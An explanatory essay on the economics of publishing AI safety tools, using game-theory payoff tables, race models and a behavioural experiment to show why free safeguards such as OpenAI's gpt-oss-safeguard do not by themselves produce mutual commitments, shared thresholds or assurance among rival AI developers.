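# What publishing AI safety tools cannot supply: commitments, common thresholds and assurance among rival developers

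## What does an AI developer give rivals when it publishes a safety tool, and what is left out?

A safety tool is software, a method or a dataset that helps a developer test, monitor or restrain an AI model. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop such tools for their own use. Sometimes one of them publishes a tool online for anyone to use, including competitors, and asks for nothing in return. This unilateral release requires no negotiation, inspector or law, and it can work even between companies that distrust each other.

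Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could push AI companies to spend less on safety than they themselves would like, because a company that slows down to be careful may lose ground to one that does not. They called this a collective-action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. A free safety tool gives rivals a new way to work on safety, but their choices also depend on the cost of running it and on what each expects of the others.

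### A free tool and the cost of running it

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that check whether a text breaks a rule. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models take a written policy and the content to check against it, and return a verdict with the reasoning behind it. The operator of a video-game forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and get back a label for each post. An AI developer could do the same with its chatbot's answers. Users can change the policy just by editing it, whereas older classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) learn from thousands of labelled examples and must be retrained when the policy changes.

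Anyone can download the models for free, and the licence lets them use, modify and deploy the models without paying.

Whoever runs the tool must maintain it without help. The larger version fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI, which is no burden to a large company. But checking every conversation on a popular service may well be, because the model reasons through each item, and OpenAI warned that the tool "can be time and compute-intensive". In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for closer checking, and sometimes runs the slower check in the background while the user already has an answer. Even so, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches.

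OpenAI's release gave rivals much of its know-how, but not quite the tool it uses itself. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to judge each text under several policies at once and got credit only if every judgment was right. OpenAI's internal version scored 52.2%, the larger published model 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. On a moderation dataset from 2022, there was no such gap.

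The safety cost is what a developer gives up by using a safeguard, apart from the price of obtaining it. Computing power is the easiest part to measure. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Any extra computing power for safety has to come from customers or capability research, even if the lab has no competitors. Other safety costs are harder to quantify. Askell and colleagues mention a speed limit on self-driving cars, which makes the product safer but also worse, and a company that declines to build a lucrative facial-recognition system out of concern for civil liberties.

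By 2026 developers were reporting burdens of this kind in some detail. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of a new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (inference means running a model rather than training it). The company had also halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The monitoring system also takes staff time. When it raises a highest-priority alarm, three teams have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they should pause the work.

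The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not pass the bill on to customers, and that Anthropic had argued days earlier that its own safeguards were solid enough for it not to slow down. Anthropic may have been right, so the contrast does not prove that it cut corners, but for those weeks OpenAI faced a delay that its closest rival did not. In November, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the long first stage of training, for the company's next model. He called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A published tool might shorten some of the security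 and alignment work for which Anthropic wanted the time, but rivals can go on training during the rest of the delay.

### Knowledge is a public good, and computing power is not

Economists classify goods by whether they are rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves less for others, and whether they are excludable, meaning somebody can keep others from using them. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give international examples of the four combinations in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. An oil reserve is both rivalrous and excludable (a private good). Fish in the ocean are rivalrous but not excludable (a common good). A satellite network is excludable but not rivalrous (a club good). A stable climate is neither rivalrous nor excludable (a public good).

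Once published, a safety method is a public good, like the climate. Any number of developers can use the same code without leaving less of it for others. While OpenAI kept its method to itself, the method was a club good with one member, but after releasing it under an open licence, the company could no longer exclude anyone. Blomquist and colleagues find that much of the knowledge safety research produces is also a public good. The computing power, funding and specialised staff it uses are instead rivalrous and excludable. For example, a processor checking conversations cannot train a new model at the same time.

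Publication therefore works very well for research. One developer does the work and everyone can use the result, including small firms that could never have built a monitor themselves. Markets tend to supply too little research of this kind, because a company cannot charge everyone who benefits from it and each company has a reason to wait for another to fund it. A developer that publishes anyway makes up for this shortfall. Blomquist and colleagues' main reservation is about tools that also make models more capable, which a developer or government may not want to give to a competitor.

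The benefits of *using* a safeguard are also largely public. When a developer restrains its model, people everywhere are a little safer, including those who work for its competitors, but the developer alone bears the burden. Developers can therefore free-ride on other people's research and on other people's restraint. Publishing a safety tool ends the wait for someone else to do the research, but developers remain just as tempted to rely on others' restraint.

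### Goods that take more than one developer to make

Coordination goods are benefits that exist only if several developers act together. Restraint by several developers at once, for example, has a value that no single developer can produce, however much code it shares. Four coordination goods matter most here.

Mutual commitment is an exchange of promises. For example, two companies might each promise not to start a training run that their monitors do not cover, on condition that the other makes the same promise. Simultaneous adoption means that rivals take up a safeguard at about the same time. If all the large chatbot companies began refusing the same questions about pathogens on the same day, a customer refused by one could not get answers from another. A shared threshold is a stated level of capability or danger at which every developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt, such as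 an agreed score on a test of hacking skill. Assurance about rivals is good evidence of what they are doing, such as an outside inspector's confirmation that a competitor uses a fifth of its inference compute for monitoring.

gpt-oss-safeguard supplies none of these, and that is no defect in the software. The licence permits use and does not require it. A rival may download the models in one month and switch them on half a year later, or never. A count of downloads would show at most who has a copy, which is a long way from showing who runs it and on what share of the traffic. As for a threshold, OpenAI advertises the opposite: "The developer always decides what policy to use". That is sensible for a gaming forum. It also means that two AI companies could run identical software and draw the line in quite different places. Publication does not even bind the publisher, which could stop using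 its own method tomorrow and leave the public copy online.

### Two developers and one safeguard

How much the missing commitments, common thresholds and assurance matter depends on the safety cost. A simple game, with numbers invented for illustration, shows exactly how. Two developers, North and South, can both obtain the same safeguard, and each chooses either to use it (Safe) or to do without it (Fast).

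The safeguard brings its user a private benefit *a* = 3 whatever the rival does. Askell and colleagues describe where such a benefit may come from: customers who prefer a safer product, a better reputation, less trouble with courts and regulators. Using the safeguard costs *k*. If both developers use it, each gains a further *J* = 5, because some dangers recede only when both are careful (a disaster at South could bring public anger and new restrictions down on North as well). A developer that is safe alone loses *m* = 2 to its rival, in customers or in its position in the race, and the rival gains those 2. If both are fast, both get 0. North's payoff comes first in each cell:

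| | South: Safe | South: Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **North: Safe** | *a* + *J* − *k*, *a* + *J* − *k* | *a* − *k* − *m*, *m* |
| **North: Fast** | *m*, *a* − *k* − *m* | 0, 0 |

Take an expensive safeguard, with *k* = 7:

| | South: Safe | South: Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **North: Safe** | 1, 1 | −6, 2 |
| **North: Fast** | 2, −6 | 0, 0 |

If South is safe, North gets 2 by being fast and only 1 by being safe. If South is fast, North gets 0 by being fast and −6 by being safe. North does better by being fast either way. South is in the same position, so both go fast and get 0, although both would have got 1 if both had been safe. This is a free-rider problem, which game theorists know as the prisoner's dilemma. Both developers have the tool for free and don't use it. Trust would not help, since even a developer that is certain its rival will be safe gains by going fast. Something has to change the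 payoffs, for example a penalty for not using the tool.

At *k* = 4 the game is of another kind:

| | South: Safe | South: Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **North: Safe** | 4, 4 | −3, 2 |
| **North: Fast** | 2, −3 | 0, 0 |

Now each developer does best by matching its rival. If South is safe, North prefers 4 to 2 and is safe too. If South is fast, North prefers 0 to −3 and is fast too. Both-safe and both-fast are each stable, because neither developer would gain by changing its choice alone, but both-safe is better for everyone. This is an assurance problem, or stag hunt, named after the story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each be tempted away by a hare. A developer here would move fast out of fear of being the only careful one, not to take advantage of its rival.

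Finally a cheap safeguard, with *k* = 0.5:

| | South: Safe | South: Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **North: Safe** | 7.5, 7.5 | 0.5, 2 |
| **North: Fast** | 2, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If its rival is safe, a developer gets 7.5 by playing safe and 2 by playing fast. If its rival is fast, it gets 0.5 by playing safe and 0 by playing fast. Safe is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. Developers in this position who go without the safeguard probably do not know how to build it. That is a knowledge-sharing problem, and publication solves it completely. Publication also benefits the publisher. Suppose only North has the know-how. North uses the safeguard alone and gets 0.5. Once North publishes, South adopts the safeguard out of self-interest, and North's payoff rises to 7.5 without any negotiation.

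The borders between these cases follow from three comparisons. Against a fast rival, Safe beats Fast when *a* − *k* − *m* > 0, or *k* < *a* − *m* = 1. Against a safe rival, Safe beats Fast when *a* + *J* − *k* > *m*, or *k* < *a* + *J* − *m* = 6. Both developers prefer both-safe to both-fast when *a* + *J* − *k* > 0, or *k* < *a* + *J* = 8. When the cost *k* is below 1, a developer needs only the know-how. From 1 to 6 there is an assurance problem, and from 6 to 8 a free-rider problem. Above 8, an agreement to use the safeguard would leave both developers worse off, though the public might still want it, because the table does not include harm to outsiders.

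A developer with no rival would gain *a* − *k* from the safeguard and would use it at any cost below 3. When the cost is between 1 and 3, competition alone can deter a developer from using a safeguard that would otherwise be worth its cost, which is the effect Askell and colleagues warned about.

Whether a safeguard falls above the limit of 8 depends on how much of the danger the players count. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race in which two reckless companies earn 2 each per round and two careful ones earn 1 each. Game theorists call this a Deadlock, and on those figures the companies have nothing to gain by coordinating. But recklessness also builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole race, two careful companies can expect 59 each, while two reckless ones can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of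 avoiding that loss. The game changes from a Deadlock to a dilemma once the risk passes about 13%, because both companies then do better if both are careful.

Researchers disagree about which game the real race resembles. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish cases where individual and collective interests diverge, as in the prisoner's dilemma, from cases where they converge, and hold that collective action is generally easier where they converge. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for language models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites several writers who see races between states as a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance problem, because they think racing raises the danger of war and loss of control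 for everybody. In the example above, the two games differ only in the cost *k*. The dispute may therefore have no general answer, and one safeguard may pose an assurance problem while another with a higher *k* poses a free-rider problem in the same industry and year.

### How confident must a developer be?

In an assurance problem the outcome turns on expectations. Let *p* be the probability that North assigns to South being safe. Being safe is then worth *p*(*a* + *J* − *k*) + (1 − *p*)(*a* − *k* − *m*) to North, and being fast is worth *pm*. Multiplied out, the value of being safe is *a* − *k* − *m* + *pJ* + *pm*. The term *pm* stands on both sides of the comparison and drops out, so North should be safe when

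*p* > (*k* + *m* − *a*) / *J*.

The numerator is what North loses by being the only careful developer, and the denominator is the extra gain from being careful together. The required confidence is 3/5, or 60%, at *k* = 4 and 1/5, or 20%, at *k* = 2. Each one-unit increase in *k* adds 20 percentage points, from 0% at *k* = 1 to 100% at *k* = 6. At *k* = 7 the formula gives 120%, which is impossible to reach, so the free-rider problem returns.

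Under the formula, publishing a safety tool can lower the confidence a developer needs in its rival, but it does not itself supply that confidence. Suppose the safeguard costs 2 to develop and 2 to run. A developer that builds its own bears a total cost of 4 and needs 60% confidence that its rival will be careful. If someone publishes the tool, only the running cost of 2 remains, and 20% is enough. Two developers that each put the other's chance of being careful at 40% would both have gone fast before the release. After it, both are careful, and each gets 6 instead of 0. If each had put the chance at 10%, the release would have changed nothing, because 10% is still below the 20% they need.

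The formula is a special case of a condition that Askell and colleagues derive for any two-company game of this form. They use it to identify five factors that favour cooperation: trust that the other company will cooperate, a high value of mutual cooperation, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting a cooperative rival, and a bad outcome when neither cooperates. A cheaper safeguard raises the value of mutual cooperation and reduces the loss from cooperating alone. It does not change the payoff of 2 that a fast developer gets when its rival is careful, or the outcome when both are fast.

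Askell and colleagues point out that trust and incentives are not independent, which favours publication. A developer has more reason to expect a rival to cooperate when cooperation has become easier for that rival. North knows that the release has lowered South's requirement to 20% as well, and may therefore think South more likely to cooperate. This reasoning is sound, but it requires North to have some idea of what the safeguard costs South to run and what South believes about North, and the published code provides neither. Askell and colleagues add that both trust and distrust can reinforce themselves, so a visible loss of confidence on one side gives the other a reason to lose confidence too.

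In reality there are more than two developers, and they are unequal. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a two-company race to more companies, and the number can matter a good deal. If the joint gain *J* required four rivals all to be careful (a weakest-link problem), and each independently had an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all four were careful would be only about 41%. Confidence that was ample against one rival at *k* = 4 would then fall short. Inequality matters because a developer that is behind may care more about losing further ground. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* states its finding, and in one pattern of play in the theoretical race model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the firm behind always races while the leader sometimes pauses.

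Askell and colleagues list further simplifications in their own two-company game that also apply here. Real companies can be more or less careful, but the game allows only Safe and Fast. They may neglect safety without having decided to, and they may misread what a rival is doing. They also interact repeatedly, so each can reward or punish the other's conduct, and a game with a single choice probably makes cooperation look harder than it is. Speed may not bring much advantage either, since in many markets later entrants did better than the pioneer. If *m* were 0 in the example, the assurance problem would cover costs from 3 to 8, and the free-rider problem, which covers a range of costs *m* wide, would disappear.

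## Does cheaper safety slow a race between developers?

In the example of North and South, each developer chose only whether to use a safeguard. Real developers also choose how fast to build stronger models. If a published tool makes each new model less dangerous, a developer can keep its old speed and benefit from the lower risk, or speed up until some of the risk returns, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

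Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed in an early race model (2016) how a prize for finishing first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), includes a thought experiment similar to publishing a safety tool. Researchers discover a fairly cheap way to make many, though not all, AI systems act according to human values, and they tell every relevant company and government about it. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, the post that introduced the app, warned that technical safety research alone may still not be enough. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) similarly found in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably promote safety when their rivals are almost as safety-conscious.

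In two models from the autumn of 2026, developers choose their speed. In one, faster progress in safety can lead racing developers to show restraint. In the other, developers mostly respond to better safety research by racing harder, which cancels part of the benefit.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh consider two firms that can set their speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold is the level of capability that existing safety research and institutions can handle, not a rule. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

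Disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, usually rises and never falls as the firm moves further above it. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because the capability already in use stays above the threshold until safety catches up. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, even if one of them had been careful.

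Until then, a firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns profits of e^(*αA* − *βB*). Its own progress raises its profits at rate *α* and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*, so both firms earn more if they advance together. Racing takes them ever further above the threshold. Pacing means slowing capability growth so that safety can keep up. In this model, firms that pace move along the threshold at speed *g*, with no danger but less growth.

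The growth a firm gives up by pacing depends on whether its rival also paces. If both pace, each gives up (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because a slower rival also does each firm less harm. If its rival keeps racing, the firm gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, which is more. Fudenberg and Koh compare both amounts with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as it is when the danger changes during the race.

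If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), both firms race, and no equilibrium (stable outcome) keeps them on the threshold permanently. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Between these values, both are equilibria.

One of their examples lies in the middle region. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Two firms that start level on the threshold get 0.40 each if they pace forever and 0.345 if they race forever, measured against their initial profits. But if one firm has a small lead and its rival always races, the leader gets 0.340 by pacing until the rival catches up, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing immediately. So the leader races, although both firms would be better off if both paced. North and South faced the same kind of assurance problem at *k*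 = 4.

In the low-risk region, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so neither would gain from an agreement to pace. This makes the region a Deadlock rather than a free-rider problem. Firms in this model lose only their own profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

### What faster safety progress does to the two firms

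A higher *g* lowers both cutoffs, because firms give up less by pacing when the threshold moves quickly. It also makes racing less dangerous, because racers do not get as far above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is at least as strong as the second if the hazard rises at most in proportion to the distance above the threshold, apart from a possible jump at the threshold. In that case, faster safety progress can only widen the range of conditions in which firms pace and narrow the range in which they race.

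The change can be large. Suppose the hazard is 0.4 at any distance above the threshold, with *α* and *β* as before. At *g* = 0.5 the firms can only race. From 0.6 to 0.8 they can either race or pace, and above 0.8 they can only pace. Firms that could not have restrained themselves with slower safety research do so when it is faster, without signing an agreement. This is the best theoretical argument for publishing safety tools during a race.

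However, this result depends on how the danger begins. With a constant hazard, the first step over the threshold brings the full danger. If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance past the threshold (a linear hazard), faster safety progress keeps racers so close to the threshold that racing becomes less dangerous about as quickly as pacing becomes cheaper. The cutoffs now apply to the slope, which is the hazard added by each unit of distance. As *g* approaches 1, they fall towards 2 and 4 at the same profit and discount rates, but never reach zero. So if danger builds up gradually enough, firms will still race even when safety research moves almost as fast as they do.

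A single published tool may also act more like a one-time jump in the threshold than a lasting rise in its speed. A jump does not move the cutoffs. Two firms in the low-risk region would be safe for a while and then exceed the threshold again. Even pacing firms would race up to the new threshold before slowing down, so they would turn the whole improvement into extra capability, though safely. The jump would matter most to two evenly matched firms far above the threshold. In the pacing equilibrium, such firms pause only if the threshold is close enough to make the wait worthwhile, and a good tool could bring it that close.

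### Three labs and a prize for arriving first

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical labs that divide their growing computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. No level of capability in the model is entirely safe. The labs start with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If each lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research, the progression takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Gan takes the 75% as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based it on judgment.

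Safety research produces knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. At the 5% share, the danger at any given capability and pace halves about every eight months. A lab that slows down therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also runs its existing, imperfect models for longer. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay. It is measured in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period.

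Each lab wants to survive, to arrive early, and to win a prize for commercial leadership. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level.

Under a common rule, which sets one limit for every developer, a month of delay is worth accepting if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. All three labs arrive later, so none loses ground, and they lose only the interest on a delayed reward. A lab that decides alone needs a much larger reduction in hazard. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but each lab counts only its own loss, which triples the requirement to 0.75 points. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Delay also reduces the lab's chance of the prize, which adds another 7.5 points. The total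 is about 8.3 points, 33 times the requirement under the common rule.

In Gan's scenario, the common rule that is best for the three labs cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power. The labs still arrive after 69 months because computing power doubles every six months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. Few governments or companies would accept such a delay. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls to 47% at best.

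### Better safety research and faster labs

Gan then varies how productive safety research is while keeping the prize and the original dangers the same. This approximates the effect of a published tool that every lab uses. The last column of the table shows how much of the safety gain is lost because labs speed up.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs stay at 50% capability research | Share of capability research that labs choose | Risk at that share | Gain lost |
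|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 × baseline | 85.7% | 95% | 89.1% | |
| Baseline | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% | |
| 1.25 × baseline | 63.0% | 61.3% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 × baseline | 51.1% | 78.1% | 59.1% | 34% |
| 2 × baseline | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% | 29% |

With research 1.25 times as productive as at baseline, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their speed, but they speed up and it falls only to 66%. More productive research leaves less danger for a further month of delay to remove, so that month would reduce the risk by slightly less than before. The labs still require a reduction of 8.3 points to accept a month's delay, so they go faster until a month would reduce the risk by that much again.

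Better safety research makes the world safer even though it speeds up the race. Across the three improvements, labs give back 26 to 34% of the safety gain by racing faster. If safety research became twice as productive, the risk would be 44%, which is lower than under the common rule with a delay of at most a year. That is a strong argument for publishing safety tools, provided that they can double the productivity of the whole field, which is unknown. As Gan points out in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

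When safety research is weak, improving it can slow the labs down. When it is at three quarters of its baseline strength, a month's delay adds so little protection that the labs never find it worthwhile, and they put the largest share they can, 95%, into capability research. Raising safety research to the baseline cuts that share to 50%. The risk falls by 14 points, compared with 11 if the share had been 50% all along.

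The 95% figure also shows how simplified the model is. With the other 5% going to safety, no computing power is left for customers, which the model allows because it leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs. A real company needs revenue and could not speed up that much, so its speeding up might cancel less of the gain.

Gan finds a similar response when labs must spend more on safety. If every lab has to raise the share it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, all three put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk falls to 53.6%. With a common rule on speed as well, the risk falls to 4.1%.

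### One careful lab

If one lab alone cuts its capability research to the 0.06% share set by the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Similarly, a lab that alone makes a milder cut, to 10%, achieves 30% of the reduction that a common rule at 10% would.

Rivals respond because their chances of winning the prize change, so their response is not evidence that setting a good example works. According to Gan, a small change in those chances makes rivals slow down a little if the prize is large compared with the value of simply surviving, and speed up if it is small. The baseline scenario is exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

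A promise by all three labs would not hold by itself either. At the pace set by the common rule, a month of delay yields only 0.25 points, while each lab requires 8.3 to accept it, so each would gain by breaking the promise. Gan applies this argument to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which is voluntary and lets each company choose its own speed.

### When every lab publishes everything

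In Gan's model, the race ends if every lab publishes all its *capability* findings immediately, whereas publishing safety tools does not end it. The labs then share one frontier, so nobody can get ahead and speed no longer wins the prize. The hazard externality also disappears, because a lab that adds to the common frontier brings everyone's arrival forward and raises everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each lab therefore weighs the two as the labs would together, and all three slow down to the pace of the common rule.

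Gan names three ways real releases fall short of this ideal. A lab that publishes after a delay keeps its head start during that time. It may also hold some research back, which gives it a private reason to speed up again. The findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The model counts only the danger of losing control of AI, so it omits the harm someone could do on purpose with published findings.

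The proof assumes that every lab publishes everything, which itself requires coordination. If only one lab publishes its capability findings, it helps its two rivals and gets nothing back, and they can still get ahead of it with their own private results. The proof doesn't show why any lab would start publishing. A lab that secretly kept one important discovery would also have the head start that the arrangement is supposed to eliminate.

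### How far the numbers can be trusted

Gan reruns the main comparison with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, so the gap in risk between racing and coordination is 21 points, down from 69 in the main comparison. A racing lab requires a 1.7-point reduction in risk to accept a month of delay. That is about seven times the reduction required under the common rule, down from 33 times.

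The prize also matters less when the risk is lower. Making the prize independent of arrival dates would by itself close 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule in the high-risk (75%) scenario, and 69% in the low-risk (25%) scenario. These figures overstate the prize's importance, because the result depends on which cause is removed first. If labs already took full account of the hazard they impose on others, removing the race for the prize would close only 39% of the gap in the high-risk scenario and 20% in the low-risk one. A policy aimed only at the commercial rewards for speed could therefore disappoint.

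The calibration fails below a full-speed risk of about 12%, because the value of a month is then so low that labs would exceed the 50% share even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give medians below that threshold, at 5 to 10%. Gan argues that the model's probability should be higher than these general estimates because it applies only if AI goes through a full-speed takeoff. That is reasonable, but it leaves much room for disagreement about which scenario is relevant. The 27% for a single careful lab and the 26 to 34% for lost safety gains both come from the 75% scenario.

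The model also assumes that labs race rather than predicting it. Gan supposes that three labs each put half of their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. If a head start mattered half as much, the same labs would put in about 8%, and the risk would be 49%. Two labs would put in 11%, and four would go to the limit of 95%. The direction of these effects seems more trustworthy than their size. Each lab must also keep one research share for the whole period, so it cannot slow down when danger appears or respond to a rival's move, as the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can.

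That difference helps explain why the two models seem to disagree about the effect of better safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can settle on a safe speed, and each can make its restraint depend on the other's, whereas Gan's labs can do neither. Yet in both models better safety speeds up development once the firms are pacing, because a pacing firm moves at exactly the threshold speed. The difference is that pacing firms take on no extra danger when they speed up.

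### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people, rather than modelled firms, behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant ran a company in a race against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more whatever the opponent did. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

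The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2. But the winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Participants played Unsafe 55.8% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 56.4% at 90%. In a simplified version of the game with four strategies, the only equilibrium at 90% is to start with Safe and then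 copy the opponent, which would suggest much more caution than participants showed.

The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, and its members played Unsafe 64.0% of the time. This looks like the behaviour Gan's model predicts, with people taking more risks when the risks are smaller. But the evidence is weak because the groups differed in other ways. In the 10% group, 69% of the players came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe play was statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not after the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

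The effect, if real, is small compared with the change in danger. At these average rates of Unsafe play, a winner would face a setback risk of about 33% under the 60% maximum and about 6% under the 10% maximum. If behaviour had not changed, the second figure would have been 5.6%. On this rough calculation, players offset only about 3% of the gain in safety, far less than Gan's labs do. They also had less room to increase their Unsafe play, because they were already choosing it more than half the time.

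The experiment's most robust result is that players whose opponent had just played Unsafe had roughly twice the odds of playing Unsafe themselves. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were behind tended to be less likely to choose it again. These results come from exploratory analyses that the researchers devised after their original predictions had failed, and the researchers warn against reading them as cause and effect.

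Still, lowering the maximum risk from 90% to 60% made no visible difference to how players behaved, while the behaviour of one other person did. If developers are anything like these players, a tool that reduces the danger may affect their speed less than learning that a rival has cut corners. The comparison is limited because each player risked only their own winnings. A careless player could not ruin a careful one, whereas the two models involve a shared catastrophe.

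Language models are not good substitutes for such players. *Humans Are More Diverse* ran the same race with seven models and found that a model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play also reacted quite differently to opponents and to being behind.

### What real developers may not satisfy

The firms in both models know how dangerous their technology is, but real developers disagree about this and act on what they believe. A company that thinks the hazard is low will race as if it were in Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk region, even if the true hazard would justify pacing. Evidence of danger could therefore slow a race more than a better safeguard would. For example, a published test that reveals a dangerous ability in every developer's models may change developers' beliefs about the hazard, which a cheaper monitor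 would not do.

The models also assume that firms care only about their own gains and losses, and that they give full weight to the chance of their own ruin. The first assumption may be too pessimistic, since some developers have delayed their own work at considerable cost, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. The second may be too optimistic, since a manager who would profit from success within two years and lose only a job in a disaster might well give the risk of ruin less weight.

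In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, each firm can also always see its rival's capability. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built. The model's firms face identical conditions, except that one may have a lead. Real developers are less alike, and a company trying to catch up may think that a rule that suits the leader would keep it behind.

Both models also assume that every developer adopts an improvement in safety. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises for both firms, and all of Gan's labs become better at safety research. But a published tool reduces the danger only from the AI systems of developers that use it. In Gan's scenario, each of the three labs accounts for a third of the danger when all move at the same speed, so if one didn't use the tool, its third of the danger would remain however careful the other two became.

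## Do rivals adopt safety tools that cost nothing to obtain?

The effect of a published safety tool depends on how many developers use it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long held that a company that behaves well and publishes its methods gives its competitors strong reasons to follow. He calls this the "race to the top" and restated the idea at length in a November 2026 essay that also disclosed Anthropic's pretraining delay.

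### The race to the top

Amodei argues that one careful company can improve the others in three ways. They can adopt its published technical methods. Its responsible practices attract the best people, so competitors who want to hire them have to match those practices. And its detailed analyses of risk, once published, help the public and governments supervise the whole industry. He argues that Anthropic's existence therefore reduces the overall danger. He adds that he does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

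Amodei gives most detail on recruits. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. Customers and the press sometimes exert similar pressure. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody organises it, which he says leads people to underestimate its strength.

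This argument is serious because very few people can build the most capable models, and even a manager who cares nothing about safety will notice when several of these people go elsewhere over a missing safeguard. In the example of North and South, such recruits add to the private benefit *a*, so a costlier safeguard becomes worth using whatever the rival does. The pressure can continue even after every company has adopted the safeguard. It no longer attracts recruits at that point, but a company that dropped it would stand out.

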